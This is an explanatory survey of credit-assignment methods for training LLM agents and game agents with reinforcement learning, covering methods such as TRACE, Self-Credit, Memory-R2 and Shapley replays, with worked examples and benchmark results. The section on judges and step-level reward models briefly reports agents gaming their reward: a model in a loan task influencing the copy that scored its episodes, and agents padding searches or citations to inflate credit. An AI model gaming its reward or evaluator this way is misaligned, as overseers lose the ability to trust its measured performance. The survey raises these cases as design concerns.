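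The step-level advantage gets a weight of 0.75 for a response of average surprise and all the weight for one twice as surprising. The idea is that an unlikely response often marks a point where the model could have acted differently. In a check on 32 tasks, two fresh responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the more surprising of two steps and 10% of the time at the other. But different actions don't always lead to different outcomes, and surprise may also come from unusual wording.

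On the same two benchmarks and model sizes, *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 96.9% and 98.2% on ALFWorld and 81.0% and 83.6% on WebShop. The results for other methods come from earlier papers with different training setups, so the paper's own control runs on ALFWorld with the smaller model are more informative:

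| Weight on the step-level advantage | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole attempt only) | 85.9 |
| 0.5 | 93.1 |
| 1 (step only) | 84.6 |
| GACA | 96.9 |
| GACA's weights, shuffled within each attempt | 88.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from using both advantages. Adapting the weight adds another 3.8 percentage points, or about five of the 128 test tasks. Each result comes from a single training run. The added computation takes only 0.09 seconds in an iteration of about 372 seconds, because the model has already computed the probabilities. Changing the weights makes almost no difference at the first step, where GiGPO's two advantages are nearly equal.

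### Scoring each turn by the predicted answer

On the open web, an agent rarely reaches exactly the same state twice, so *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) instead measures how much each tool call helps a fixed model predict the correct answer. This resembles the RUDDER-like method for chains of reasoning, which also scores existing text.

After each tool call k, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the attempt so far. Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability that it gives to the tokens of the correct answer. The remaining gap, the value and the credit for the next call are

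dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

Vₖ = log(d₀/dₖ)

δₖ = Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ = log(dₖ/dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the gap earns a credit of log 2, about 0.69. The logarithm makes the credit depend on the share of the gap that the call closes. If ℓ rises from −0.2 to −0.1, the call earns 0.41, but the same rise from −5.1 to −5.0 earns only 0.02. The credits add up to the total change in V, so the agent can't get more credit by repeating searches that don't raise V.

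In one failed attempt, the five tool calls earned +1.47, +0.13, +1.49, 0 and −4.83. The agent had found enough to answer correctly by the third call, but in the fifth it looked for a phrase it had used in an earlier query, found it and gave it as the answer. The penalty fell only on the fifth call, as intended, whereas GRPO would penalize all five equally.

The credit used in training is less precise, because a search may only turn up a link that proves useful when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore average each call's credit with those of the next two, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Calls near the end also receive part of the outcome advantage. The total for a call is

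A = A(outcome) + 0.2 × r(turn)

In the failed attempt, the first call's averaged credit is 1.04. If the outcome advantage is −1, the call's total advantage is about −0.79, so training still discourages the good search, though less than GRPO would. The third call gets a lower total advantage than under GRPO because the mistake two calls later falls within its window.

Even so, the results improved. Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on synthetic questions that required several documents. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and on three benchmarks that use the open web.

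| | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average of four, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average of four, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 29.7 | 28.2 | 39.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO with both models, so falling back on GRPO when states don't repeat doesn't guarantee that GiGPO will do at least as well. TRACE needs no new continuations or trained critic, but the frozen model has to score every attempt in an additional pass. TRACE also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for a program spread over many files, where a correct solution can take many forms.

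### Letting the agent cite its useful turns

Self-Credit takes its first estimate of credit from the agent itself. When the text of an attempt grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and lists the few turns that it found decisive. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, published in October, turn these citations into weights on the GRPO advantage:

Aₜ = wₜ × A

An agent rewarded for its own citations could cite every turn, so the method checks those citations against the other attempts at the same question. Two searches count as the same if the documents they return overlap enough.

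| Cited turn | Weight in a successful attempt | Weight in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by at least two successes and no failures | 2.5 | – |
| Cited by both successes and failures | 1 | 1 |
| Cited by at least two failures and no successes | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Any other cited turn | 1.5 | 1 |

Uncited tool calls keep a weight of 1. No weight is below 1, so the method never reduces the penalty for a good search in a failed attempt. In the four-attempt example, if attempts 1 and 2 both cite the good search, it gets +1 in attempt 1 and −1 in attempt 2, as in GRPO. If only attempt 1 cites it, it gets +1.5 and −1, so the group's combined update slightly favors the search.

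On 83 test questions from BrowseComp-Plus, Yin and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| SUPO (summaries, no credit for turns) | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| ECHO (credit for turns the agent keeps) | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

SUPO is the fairest comparison for Self-Credit because it also lets the agent summarize. Self-Credit scored 8.5 and 10.1 points higher than SUPO. With a smaller model, Gemma4-E4B, Self-Credit also beat the best alternative by about five points on each of two research benchmarks.

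Citing random turns lowered accuracy to 32.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for the larger one, so the agent's choice of turns is informative. Removing the penalty for repeated failures lowered accuracy more, to 26.5% and 34.9%, and the smaller model kept searching without settling on an answer.

Self-Credit uses no judge or additional attempts, but it needs an extra summary at the end of each attempt. Its agents also took about 38 turns per question, compared with 11–13 for GRPO. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they treat turns as independent, although opening a page depends on the search that found it.

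### Credit for memory writes

Notes that an agent writes for later use are the closest match to the potion. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reads a long conversation in up to 32 sessions. It picks out facts and adds, updates or deletes entries in a memory. Later, another model answers questions using only that memory.

GRPO compares the attempts as if they had faced the same situation, but after a few sessions each has a different memory. If the agent fails a question about session 10, it may have recorded that session badly, inherited a faulty memory or overwritten the fact in session 20. Memory-R2 uses two scores to separate these causes. In both, Qₜ is the set of questions about session t:

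global score = quality of the final memory on Qₜ

local score = quality of the memory right after session t on Qₜ

Quality is how closely the answers match the correct ones, minus a penalty for an oversized memory. To compute the local score, the method picks some sessions at random. For each, it restores the memory that one attempt had just before the session and reruns only that session several times. It then standardizes the scores among these reruns, as GRPO does among whole attempts. In the potion example, this would mean returning to the moment before the choice and making the choice several times with everything else the same.

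However, the local score comes before the rest of the game, so it measures only whether the fact is in memory at that point. Only the global score reflects whether the fact survives later rewrites until someone needs it. Those rewrites were the difficulty in the cooking games, but the global score also includes all the noise of the later sessions.

The rerun takes much less compute than finishing the conversation again. If the method reruns a quarter of the sessions, each as many times as there are full attempts, the agent processes 25% more sessions. Yan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only two conversations, first with 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. They report that it was more accurate than earlier memory agents, including ones trained with outcome rewards alone.

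### Cost and restoring the environment

Sampling continuations at every turn soon takes too much compute. For the agents that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, nine continuations from each turn, averaging about half an attempt each, would total about 38 million tokens, or nearly 290 times the original attempt. One way to reduce this is to sample at fewer points, as Memory-R2 does. Another is to sample fewer continuations from each point. VinePPO also worked with one or three, though less well than with nine.

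Many environments also can't be returned to an earlier state. An agent can reread its own text, but it can't unsend an email or undo changes to a live website. Zhang proves when restored states allow a causal comparison, and distinguishes between feeding the text back in, restoring the model's exact internal state and restoring the outside environment. Even feeding the text back in can add noise, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to see how much they vary. Memory-R2 avoids most of the problem of restoring states because its memory is a list that a program can save and its conversations are recorded, whereas a live user might reply differently the second time.

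GiGPO, GACA, TRACE and Self-Credit don't have to restore earlier states, but they depend on repeated states, a known answer or the agent's own citations.

### Judges and step-level reward models

Another way to avoid new continuations is to have a network score each step. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, learns to score steps from human labels or from the success rates of sampled continuations. A general language model can also judge steps by following written instructions. Either can score a step in an environment that the agent can't restore to an earlier state.

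These scores can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In VinePPO's critic comparison, a network that predicted outcomes well could barely rank the next steps. Training also pushes the agent toward whatever scores well, so a judge that rewards every sensible-looking search can cause the same endless loop as the flat bonus for drinking potions. An agent can also game scores that come from sampled continuations. In the loan task described earlier, the model learned to influence the fixed copy that finished its episodes.

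An agent gets no reward for padding when the scores measure changes instead of single steps. TRACE scores changes and freezes its scoring model, so the scores can't drift during training. But an agent might still raise the predicted probability of the answer by writing several guesses into its search queries, without finding any evidence.

For this reason, TRACE and Self-Credit both keep the final answer as the main source of reward. The smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 35.6% to 31.1% when Tao and colleagues gave the turn-level credit too much weight, and to 28.9%, below GRPO's, when the look-ahead was too long. Zhang recommends checking judges and step-level reward models against real continuations wherever the environment allows them.

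## Whether learned credit tracks causes

Running a new continuation shows what happens when the agent acts differently. Many methods that use less compute instead learn from finished episodes which actions tend to accompany success, but an action can accompany success without contributing to it.

### The red hat

Suppose an agent learns from records of other players' fights. Half of the players are strong and win 80% of the time, and the other half are weak and win 20% of the time. Before a fight, players can put on a red hat, which has no effect on who wins. Strong players wear it in 90% of their fights and weak players in 10%. The records show whether a player wore the hat but not whether the player was strong.

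Players with the hat win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of their fights, and players without it win 26%. When a player puts the hat on, the output of a return predictor like the one Arjona-Medina and colleagues use rises from 0.5 to 0.74. The player therefore receives a reward of 0.24 for putting on the hat, more than twice the potion's true advantage. A hindsight model also wrongly credits the hat. Players wear it in 50% of all fights and 74% of wins, so the hat's weight is 1.48 instead of 1.

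Both models are accurate, since the hat does predict wins. But the player's strength influences both the hat and the result. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder.

An agent can create the same pattern in its own records. Suppose an early version of the agent wore the hat in 10% of its fights and won 20% of all its fights, while the current version wears it in 90% and wins 80%. A predictor trained on an equal mixture of old and new fights will again credit the hat with 0.24. In RUDDER, later rewards cancel such errors, but an agent that gives those rewards little weight will still learn to wear the hat.

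A designer who knows that the hat does nothing can tell the model to ignore it. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* did this in small tasks by giving a hindsight model the causal structure of the environment. The model ignored irrelevant features of the state and learned faster.

Knowing the result can distort credit even when there is no confounder. In the earlier example with weak and strong enemies, the agent drinks potions at random, so drinking has no connection to the enemy's strength. But among the fights it loses, the enemy is strong in 87.5% of those where it drank and 75% of those where it didn't. Someone who studied only the losses might conclude that potions attract strong enemies. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that a language model asked to find the faulty step in a failed attempt is open to this bias, because it usually sees the result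 first.

### Replaying an episode with different actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, measure what actions caused by replaying finished episodes in a simulator with some of the actions replaced. The replay starts from the original starting state and follows three rules:

- For each action to be replaced, it draws a new action from a comparison policy.
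- For every other action, it repeats the original if the agent is in the same state as before. If not, it draws an action from the agent's policy.
- When the state and action both match the original, the simulator reuses the original next state and reward. Otherwise it draws new ones.

The third rule holds luck fixed wherever the replay stays on the original path. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes counterfactually guided policy search, an earlier method that also compares actions under the same luck.

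Let Z be the set of replaced actions, Y the original return and Y_Z the average return of the replays. The contribution of the actions in Z is

f(Z) = Y − Y_Z

Replacing one action at a time misassigns credit when one action's effect depends on another. Suppose the agent wins only if it drinks the potion and blocks the last attack, and it does both. The comparison policy does neither. Replacing either action turns the win into a loss, so each action would get credit for the whole win. If either action were enough to win, replacing just one would change nothing, and neither would get any credit.

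The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members, solves this problem. It replaces the actions one after another in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. For an episode with T actions, the credit for action t is

φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)], summed over all sets Z that don't contain t

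With two actions, there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½[f({1}) − f(∅)] + ½[f({1, 2}) − f({2})]

If both actions are needed to win, f is 1 whenever the replay replaces at least one of them. Each action's credit is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If either action is enough, f is 0 when the replay replaces one action and 1 when it replaces both, and each action's credit is again ½. In both cases, the credits add up to the difference the two actions made together.

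An exact calculation for T actions needs 2ᵀ sets, which is impossible for an episode of 100 steps. Li and colleagues therefore sample a few sets, mostly very small or very large, and use each replay to update the credit of every action.

### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues designed a task called SkillLuck to test whether a method can tell the two apart. The agent's first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines it, whatever the agent does.

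For an agent that acts at random, they want a method to give the first action more credit after a win on the skill branch than after a win on the luck branch, and to give the last action no credit on the luck branch. None of the existing methods they tested did both. They argue that learned predictors don't separate the agent's influence from chance, and that hindsight methods score each action separately and leave out the combined effect of later ones. The advantage correctly gives the last action zero credit on the luck branch, but it also gives the first action zero on both branches, because each branch is worth 0.5 under random play.

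The Shapley credits for the two actions that matter can be worked out for a win on the skill branch, with random play as the comparison. Replacing only the first action leaves half of the replays on the skill branch, where they all win, and sends the other half to the luck branch, where half of them win. The average return is then 0.75, so f is 0.25. Replacing the last action, alone or along with the first, lowers the average return to 0.5, so f is 0.5. The first action's credit is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.125, and the last action's is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.375. The same calculation gives the other rows.

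| Episode | Credit for the first action | Credit for the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, win | +0.125 | +0.375 |
| Skill branch, loss | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, win | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Luck branch, loss | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The last action on the luck branch gets zero credit only on average. Replacing it with a different action makes the simulator toss the coin again, so the original action still gets some credit after a lucky win. The first action also gets zero credit on average on both branches, which equals its advantage. Zero is correct for learning, because an agent that plays at random gains nothing by choosing one branch over the other. It should prefer the skill branch only after it gets better at choosing the last action there. A method can therefore fail the SkillLuck test and still update the policy correctly.

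The training results are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues stretched SkillLuck to 100 steps, moved the coin toss to the beginning of the luck branch and trained each method 50 times. Their method used the Shapley credits as rewards for PPO and a replay buffer that favors parts of episodes with large credits. Without noise, several existing methods did as well or better. When every step added random reward with a standard deviation of 3, the new method succeeded most often, while PPO and REINFORCE failed. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise canceling between the original episode and the replay. The noise cancels only where the replay follows the original path, so the cancellation helps more with the last action than with the choice of branch.

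In another task, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO but half as many simulated steps, because each episode also requires a replay.

Combinatorial Lock tests delay without noise. The agent must choose the correct action up to 25 times in a row to earn a reward of 1. At every step, it can take a shortcut that ends the episode and pays about half as much. Each run began with one successful episode in memory, so the agent didn't have to find the solution by chance. The new method was the only one that still worked beyond 10 steps, and it needed both the Shapley credits and the special replay buffer. But it used 16 replays per episode, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it had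 no advantage when total simulation is counted. It also performed worse on the longest locks, because a replay with several random replacements almost never reaches the end.

A third task shows how much the credits depend on the comparison policy. In a small grid, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. If the comparison policy is random, nearly every step of a successful episode deserves similar credit, since each one is necessary. But if the policy already walks toward the goal and only ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit.

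### What the method needs

Li and colleagues prove that their credits preserve the best policy. The Shapley values of an episode add up to Y − Y′, where Y′ is the return when the replay replaces every action. The expected gradient is then

E[(Y − Y′) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)] = E[Y Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Y′ drops out because, on average, it doesn't depend on the actions the agent actually took. It acts as a baseline.

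This argument requires the comparison policy to stay fixed during each update. Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the comparison policy. If the comparison policy changed along with the policy being evaluated, Y and Y′ would have the same average, and every policy would score zero.

The proof also covers only the total credit of an episode, although Li and colleagues state the result for actions weighted by their own credits. In SkillLuck, the last action on the skill branch has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, but its own credit is +0.375 or −0.375 because the rest goes to the first action. An agent that weights each action by its own credit would still move in the right direction here, but by less.

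The method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states and try other actions. It also assumes that the luck in one state is independent of the luck in another. Li and colleagues point out that any Markov decision process can be described this way without changing its best policy. But the assumption does affect the credit in a single episode.

Suppose the potion leaves a mark on the screen. Skipping it changes every later state, so a replay without the potion samples the whole fight again. Alternatively, suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 represents all the luck in the fight, and the replay keeps that number. The agent wins if the number is below 0.6 after drinking or below 0.4 after skipping. The table gives the credit for drinking in each case when the replay replaces only the choice of whether to drink, drawing the new choice from a comparison policy that drinks half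 the time.

| | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay redraws the fight | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Replay keeps the same luck | +0.17 | 0 | +0.10 |

The averages equal the potion's advantage. But drinking deserves blame for a loss in one version and not in the other, and no number of fights could show which version is right, because both give the same odds of winning. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* draws a similar distinction for coding agents. Changing a step and restarting estimates the change's average effect, but finding out what would have happened in one particular attempt requires reusing the original randomness.

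### When the data reveal the effect

Two propositions in Zhang's survey show what an experimenter needs to measure even the average effect of an action. One shows that the effect can be measured by restoring a state. The experimenter returns to the same state, tries the original action and a comparison action, and continues both runs under the same policy, reward rule and source of randomness. The average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of the original action's effect relative to the comparison action, because nothing else differs systematically between the runs.

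In the potion example, the average difference between drinking and skipping is 0.2. Using the same luck in both runs doesn't change this average, but it can reduce the noise. The difference reaches two standard errors after about 48 pairs of fights with independent luck, and after 16 pairs if both fights depend on the same random number, as in the table above.

The result holds only for the chosen comparison and continuation, and the comparison action has to make sense in the situation. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that in teams of language-model agents, deleting one agent's message changes what the later agents see. This biases the estimate of the message's value, and running more trials doesn't reduce the bias.

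Zhang's negative result is the case described earlier, in which a hidden property of the enemy determines whether the player drinks and the player wins every fight. Suppose the player always drinks against type A and never against type B, the two types are equally common, and the log doesn't record them. Two different worlds could produce this log:

| | Drinks against A | Skips against A | Drinks against B | Skips against B | Average effect of drinking |
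|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Win | Loss | Win | Win | +½ |
| World 2 | Win | Win | Loss | Win | −½ |

In world 1, the potion is necessary against type A and makes no difference against type B. In world 2, it makes no difference against type A and is harmful against type B. The player always drinks it against type A and never against type B, so the fights that would reveal the difference never happen. In both logs, the player wins every fight and drinks a potion in half of them, so a predictor, hindsight model or language-model judge given only the log can't distinguish the worlds.

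A few random choices would solve the problem. If the player sometimes ignored the enemy's type, they would lose some fights without the potion in world 1 and some fights with it in world 2.

Zhang therefore distinguishes credit based on restored states from credit based on logs with explicit causal assumptions, on a model of the environment, or on prediction alone. Unchecked critics, step-level reward models and judges count only as predictive. Zhang adds that any of these can be useful for training, as long as researchers don't claim more than their evidence supports.

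### Why policy gradients can tolerate wrong credit

An agent doesn't need to know what caused each win in order to improve. A policy gradient needs only the correct average direction. Let C be the credit that a method gives to action a in state s. The expected gradient is correct if

E[C | s, a] = A(s, a) + b(s)

where b can be any function of the state. Errors that average out over episodes add noise but no bias. REINFORCE relies on this completely. If the agent wears the red hat at random in its own fights, it wins equally often with and without it, and the hat's credit disappears from the average update.

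*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) explains why learned credit tracks causes when an agent learns from its own play. The agent has access to everything that influenced its choices, so no hidden factor can affect both the action and the reward. The paper's example is an athlete who is less likely to shoot, and less likely to score, when injured. The athlete can take the injury into account when learning from those shots. A coach who doesn't know about the injury will overestimate the value of shooting, because the shots taken succeed more often than they would if the athlete always shot.

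The reply therefore holds when the agent learns from its current policy, the learner has all the information that influenced each choice, and the method's errors don't favor any action on average. It doesn't apply to a predictor that learned to credit the hat from someone else's games. That error has the same sign every time, so more episodes won't remove it unless the method includes the later rewards that cancel it.

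Learning from its own play also doesn't guarantee that an agent's policy will work elsewhere. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a recommendation system whose training environment always pairs the items people click on with certain wording, so the system may learn to recommend the wording. Schulte and Poupart show that even when an agent learns from its own play, win rates aren't enough to determine whether it would have won a particular lost fight by skipping the potion.

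Two recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that credit scores often track causes poorly, but that this may not matter much for training. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) replayed 172 turns from the ALFWorld household tasks. At each turn, the agent tried its original action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations for each. The whole experiment was run twice, for a total of 27,520 continuations. The effects measured in the two runs had a correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between their rankings of the turns was only 0.33. Even with real replays, turns are therefore hard to rank reliably by credit at this sample size.

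Learned scores did worse. In an earlier set of replays, scores from a language-model judge had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured effects. The correlation for a hindsight score was 0.02, which could be due to chance. In 30 failed attempts, changing the action at the turn with the lowest hindsight score raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. This was 3.3 points better than changing the action at a random turn, but that difference could also be due to chance. Haiyue Zhang notes that poor rankings don't necessarily harm training, because a baseline can change the order of the scores without changing the expected gradient.

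Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested the effect on training directly, using a customer-service agent that looks up orders and changes a store's database. They updated each version of the agent once, from the same attempts, and varied only how they divided the credit among turns. Giving every turn the same credit raised the agent's score on new tasks from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating the credit on turns that brought the database closer to the correct final state lowered the score to 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns gave almost the same score, 0.513.

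This supports the view that training can work without precise credit, but it doesn't test accurate causal credit. In 98% of the attempts, the measure of progress changed on only one turn, when the agent updated the database. Success also depended on several earlier turns in which the agent looked up the customer, the order and the product, but those turns received no credit. In a simulated task, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of necessary steps that the reward checked separately. Targeted credit beat equal credit only when that share was above about 80%.

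## When finer credit beats a plain value function

An agent can learn from imprecise credit, so a method that computes better credit is worth using only if it speeds up learning enough to make up for the extra work. If it doubles the computation per episode, it has to at least halve the number of episodes. Replays and sampled continuations add computation directly, while other methods add a model to train and tune. R-HCA, which weights each reward by how much more likely an earlier action becomes once the reward is known, needs no critic. But its hindsight model has to score every action against every reward that arrives with it or after it. An episode of 200 steps has 20,100 such pairs, whereas a critic would make 200 estimates.

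### Varying delay and noise separately

Ramesh and colleagues built a game, Planned Catch, to find out when finer credit assignment is worth the effort. A fruit falls straight down a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row. The agent receives a reward of 1 for catching the fruit and −1 for missing it. The paddle freezes after the first L steps, so a small L creates a long delay between the last useful move and the result. The paddle starts in the middle, two moves from either edge, so the agent can catch every fruit even when L is 4.

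At every step before the last, the agent also receives a random reward of +κ or −κ. The experiment used two noise levels, κ = 0.5 and κ = 1.5, and six values of L from 4 to 40. It compared R-HCA, COCOA and an actor-critic with λ = 0.8. Each agent trained for a million steps, or about 25,600 episodes, with ten runs per setting. The test version of the game had no random rewards. An agent that ignores the fruit catches it one time in five, for an average return of −0.6.

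At the higher noise level, R-HCA did well at every value of L. The actor-critic failed almost completely at L = 4 and became competitive only at L = 40, when the last useful move comes just before the result. COCOA did worse than R-HCA at most values of L. At the lower noise level, the actor-critic was the best method at nearly every L, so a long delay alone did not make hindsight worthwhile. R-HCA's results changed little with either delay or noise, which helped it in the hard settings but left it with little improvement in the easy ones.

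The random rewards explain much of this. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 9.2 at κ = 1.5 and about 3.1 at κ = 0.5, while catching the fruit changes the return by only 2. Suppose a critic learns from full returns, and half of its episodes pass through a position that leads to a catch and half through one that leads to a miss. It needs about 340 episodes to tell the two positions apart at the higher noise level and about 38 at the lower one. The grid shows both the paddle and the fruit, so an exact critic would predict the result as soon as the paddle froze. The actor-critic failed because it couldn't learn such a critic from the noisy returns.

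The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the actor-critic. At L = 4, the result comes 35 steps after the last useful move, so with λ = 0.8 it reaches that move with a weight of only 0.0004. The more common λ = 0.95 would give a weight of 0.17, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't try it. They also tested 60 combinations of settings for R-HCA and 15 for the actor-critic, because the hindsight model has its own learning rate. They chose the settings at the higher noise level and reused them at the lower one, so more tuning might change the low-noise results for either method.

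The actor-critic did better on two standard tasks with frequent rewards. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. R-HCA, COCOA and the actor-critic all came close to the best possible score, but the actor-critic learned slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft and receives rewards based on the craft's speed, tilt and contact with the ground. The actor-critic learned faster and reached much higher returns than any of the hindsight methods.

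Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the mixed rewards in Lunar Lander made the hindsight model less accurate. In Planned Catch, a reward of 1 can only mean a catch, but the same reward in Lunar Lander may come from many combinations of speed and tilt. They suggest, but have not tested, using hindsight only at steps where it is likely to help and a critic everywhere else.

### AlphaDefect's deck-building tests

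Slay the Spire 2 has both long delays and a lot of noise. A card pick can affect fights hundreds of decisions later, and the luck of the draw influences every one of those fights. By the logic of Planned Catch, special treatment of card picks should help. During the Defect's training, Chen and colleagues tested the idea that deck building was holding the agent back. They tried five remedies:

- counterfactual labels for card picks;
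- a bias toward particular types of deck;
- ranking the offered cards by the critic's value;
- twice as many samples of non-combat decisions;
- a reward for the value of the deck.

None of the five changes produced a gain, and forcing the agent to build a particular type of deck lowered the win rate by 6 to 12 percentage points. The deck-value reward is a form of reward shaping, and the counterfactual labels come closest of the five to comparing continuations. Doubling the samples averages over more picks but doesn't change how each pick is credited.

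One possible reason for these failures is that AlphaDefect had plenty of data. The Defect trained on 6.7 billion decisions, enough for about eight million full runs, although some of those decisions were in practice fights. Finer credit mainly reduces the amount of experience needed for training, and a plain critic can average out a lot of noise over that many games. The critic can also see the deck throughout the run, so it doesn't need to remember the picks.

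A simpler way of reducing noise seemed to work well. When progress stalled, Chen and colleagues halved the learning rate and doubled the number of decisions in each update. The Regent's win rate then rose from 46% to 56%. The Silent's rose from 29% to 47% after the first change and from 53% to 63% after the second. These gains include the effect of further training, but when one of the researchers later repeated the Silent's training in a separate simulator, the win rate again jumped after the first change, from 35.4% to 47.1% within 500 updates.

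The deck-building tests are weak evidence against finer credit. They all come from a single training run of one character, and the paper reports them in one sentence, without sample sizes or margins of error. Late in that run, the win rate varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points on 1,000 seeds, so a comparison of two checkpoints could miss an improvement of two or three points. Other ideas also failed once the Defect's win rate had leveled off at 72–74%. The only improvement that held came from training one network to imitate the average of several earlier ones.

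The drop in win rate from forcing a deck type is also hard to interpret, because the agent had learned to fight with the decks it usually built. A new type of deck may have done worse because the agent lacked practice with it. A variant of the Silent agent supports this explanation. The usual version rarely picks cards that rely on small knives called shivs. The variant spent part of its training on positions from human players' runs, and it learned to use both shivs and poison. It won 72.7% of its runs, about the same as the usual version's 71.3%. A different style of deck therefore need not lower the win rate if the agent learns to play it.

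The replays of lost boss fights suggest that what happens before the fight affects the outcome. About 83% of the Defect's runs that reached the final two bosses beat both, but the agent won only 41% of the replays of its losses. If luck during the fights were the only cause, the agent should also have won about 83% of the replays. The losing runs must have reached the bosses with weaker decks or less health, or faced harder bosses. Better card picks might have prevented some of these losses, but the agent may also have been offered poor cards.

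A more accurate critic doesn't guarantee better play either. For another character, the Fool, Chen and colleagues retrained the part of the critic that evaluates fights, using only information a player can see. Its predictions on recorded positions improved, but when the agent used it to search ahead, the win rate changed by −1.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +0.9).

### Memory without better credit

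Another alternative to a special credit method is a network that remembers more, but the Transformers that Ni and colleagues tested in 2023 didn't learn to go back and read a sign, even though they could remember it over long corridors. Attention gives the network direct access to an early observation but no learning signal for the early action that made the observation available.

Shen and Li later tested a related problem with cooking games in 2026, and their findings are consistent with this result. The notes had enough room for the facts, but training the writer produced no significant gain in new games with longer delays.

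### When outcome feedback is enough

These experiments don't show whether outcome rewards contain too little information or agents use them poorly. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this question theoretically. It compares two learners that use a fixed set of recorded episodes, one that receives a reward for every step and one that receives only the total for each episode.

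Learning from outcome rewards seems to require far more data than learning from per-step rewards. Suppose an agent chose at random between two actions at each of 100 steps. Each action at each step appears in about half of the records, but any particular sequence of 100 actions has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since the outcome reward depends on the whole sequence, the learner might seem to need records of nearly every sequence.

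Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that if the data cover the states and actions a good policy would reach, learning from outcome rewards is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the episode.

A case without noise shows why. Suppose the learner guesses a reward for every state and action, and its guesses add up to the correct total in every recorded episode. Some of the guesses may still be wrong. Now take two histories that reach the same state s and then continue in the same way. Both totals are correct, and the continuation contributes the same error to each, so the errors accumulated before s must also be equal. The accumulated error therefore depends only on the state. If we call it Φ(s), the error on a step from s to s′ is

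Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping without a discount, so the learner's wrong guesses don't change which policy is best.

The argument assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards that depend only on the state and action, that the state contains everything that affects the future, and that the records include the good choices. An unmarked potion breaks the second assumption. A polynomial factor can also be large in practice. With an exact critic, the potion agent needs one episode instead of 96, and the theorem allows a gap of that size.

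The result concerns the best possible learner, not a particular algorithm such as PPO. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if step feedback works better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithm and not a lack of information in the outcomes. They also prove that any policy's advantage function is a valid step reward when the learner can run continuations. This follows from the same cancellation, since an advantage is the expected reward plus the change in that policy's value.

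An agent that has to collect its own episodes can face a much harder problem. Fan Chen, Zeyu Jia and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. For an episode of H steps, they give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best return after a number of episodes roughly proportional to

C × H³/ε²

The coverability C measures how hard it is for one dataset to cover everything that any policy might do. When C is small and the algorithm has a suitable family of functions to represent rewards and values, it can learn efficiently from outcome rewards alone. But the paper proves that some tasks require exponentially more episodes with outcome rewards than with step rewards.

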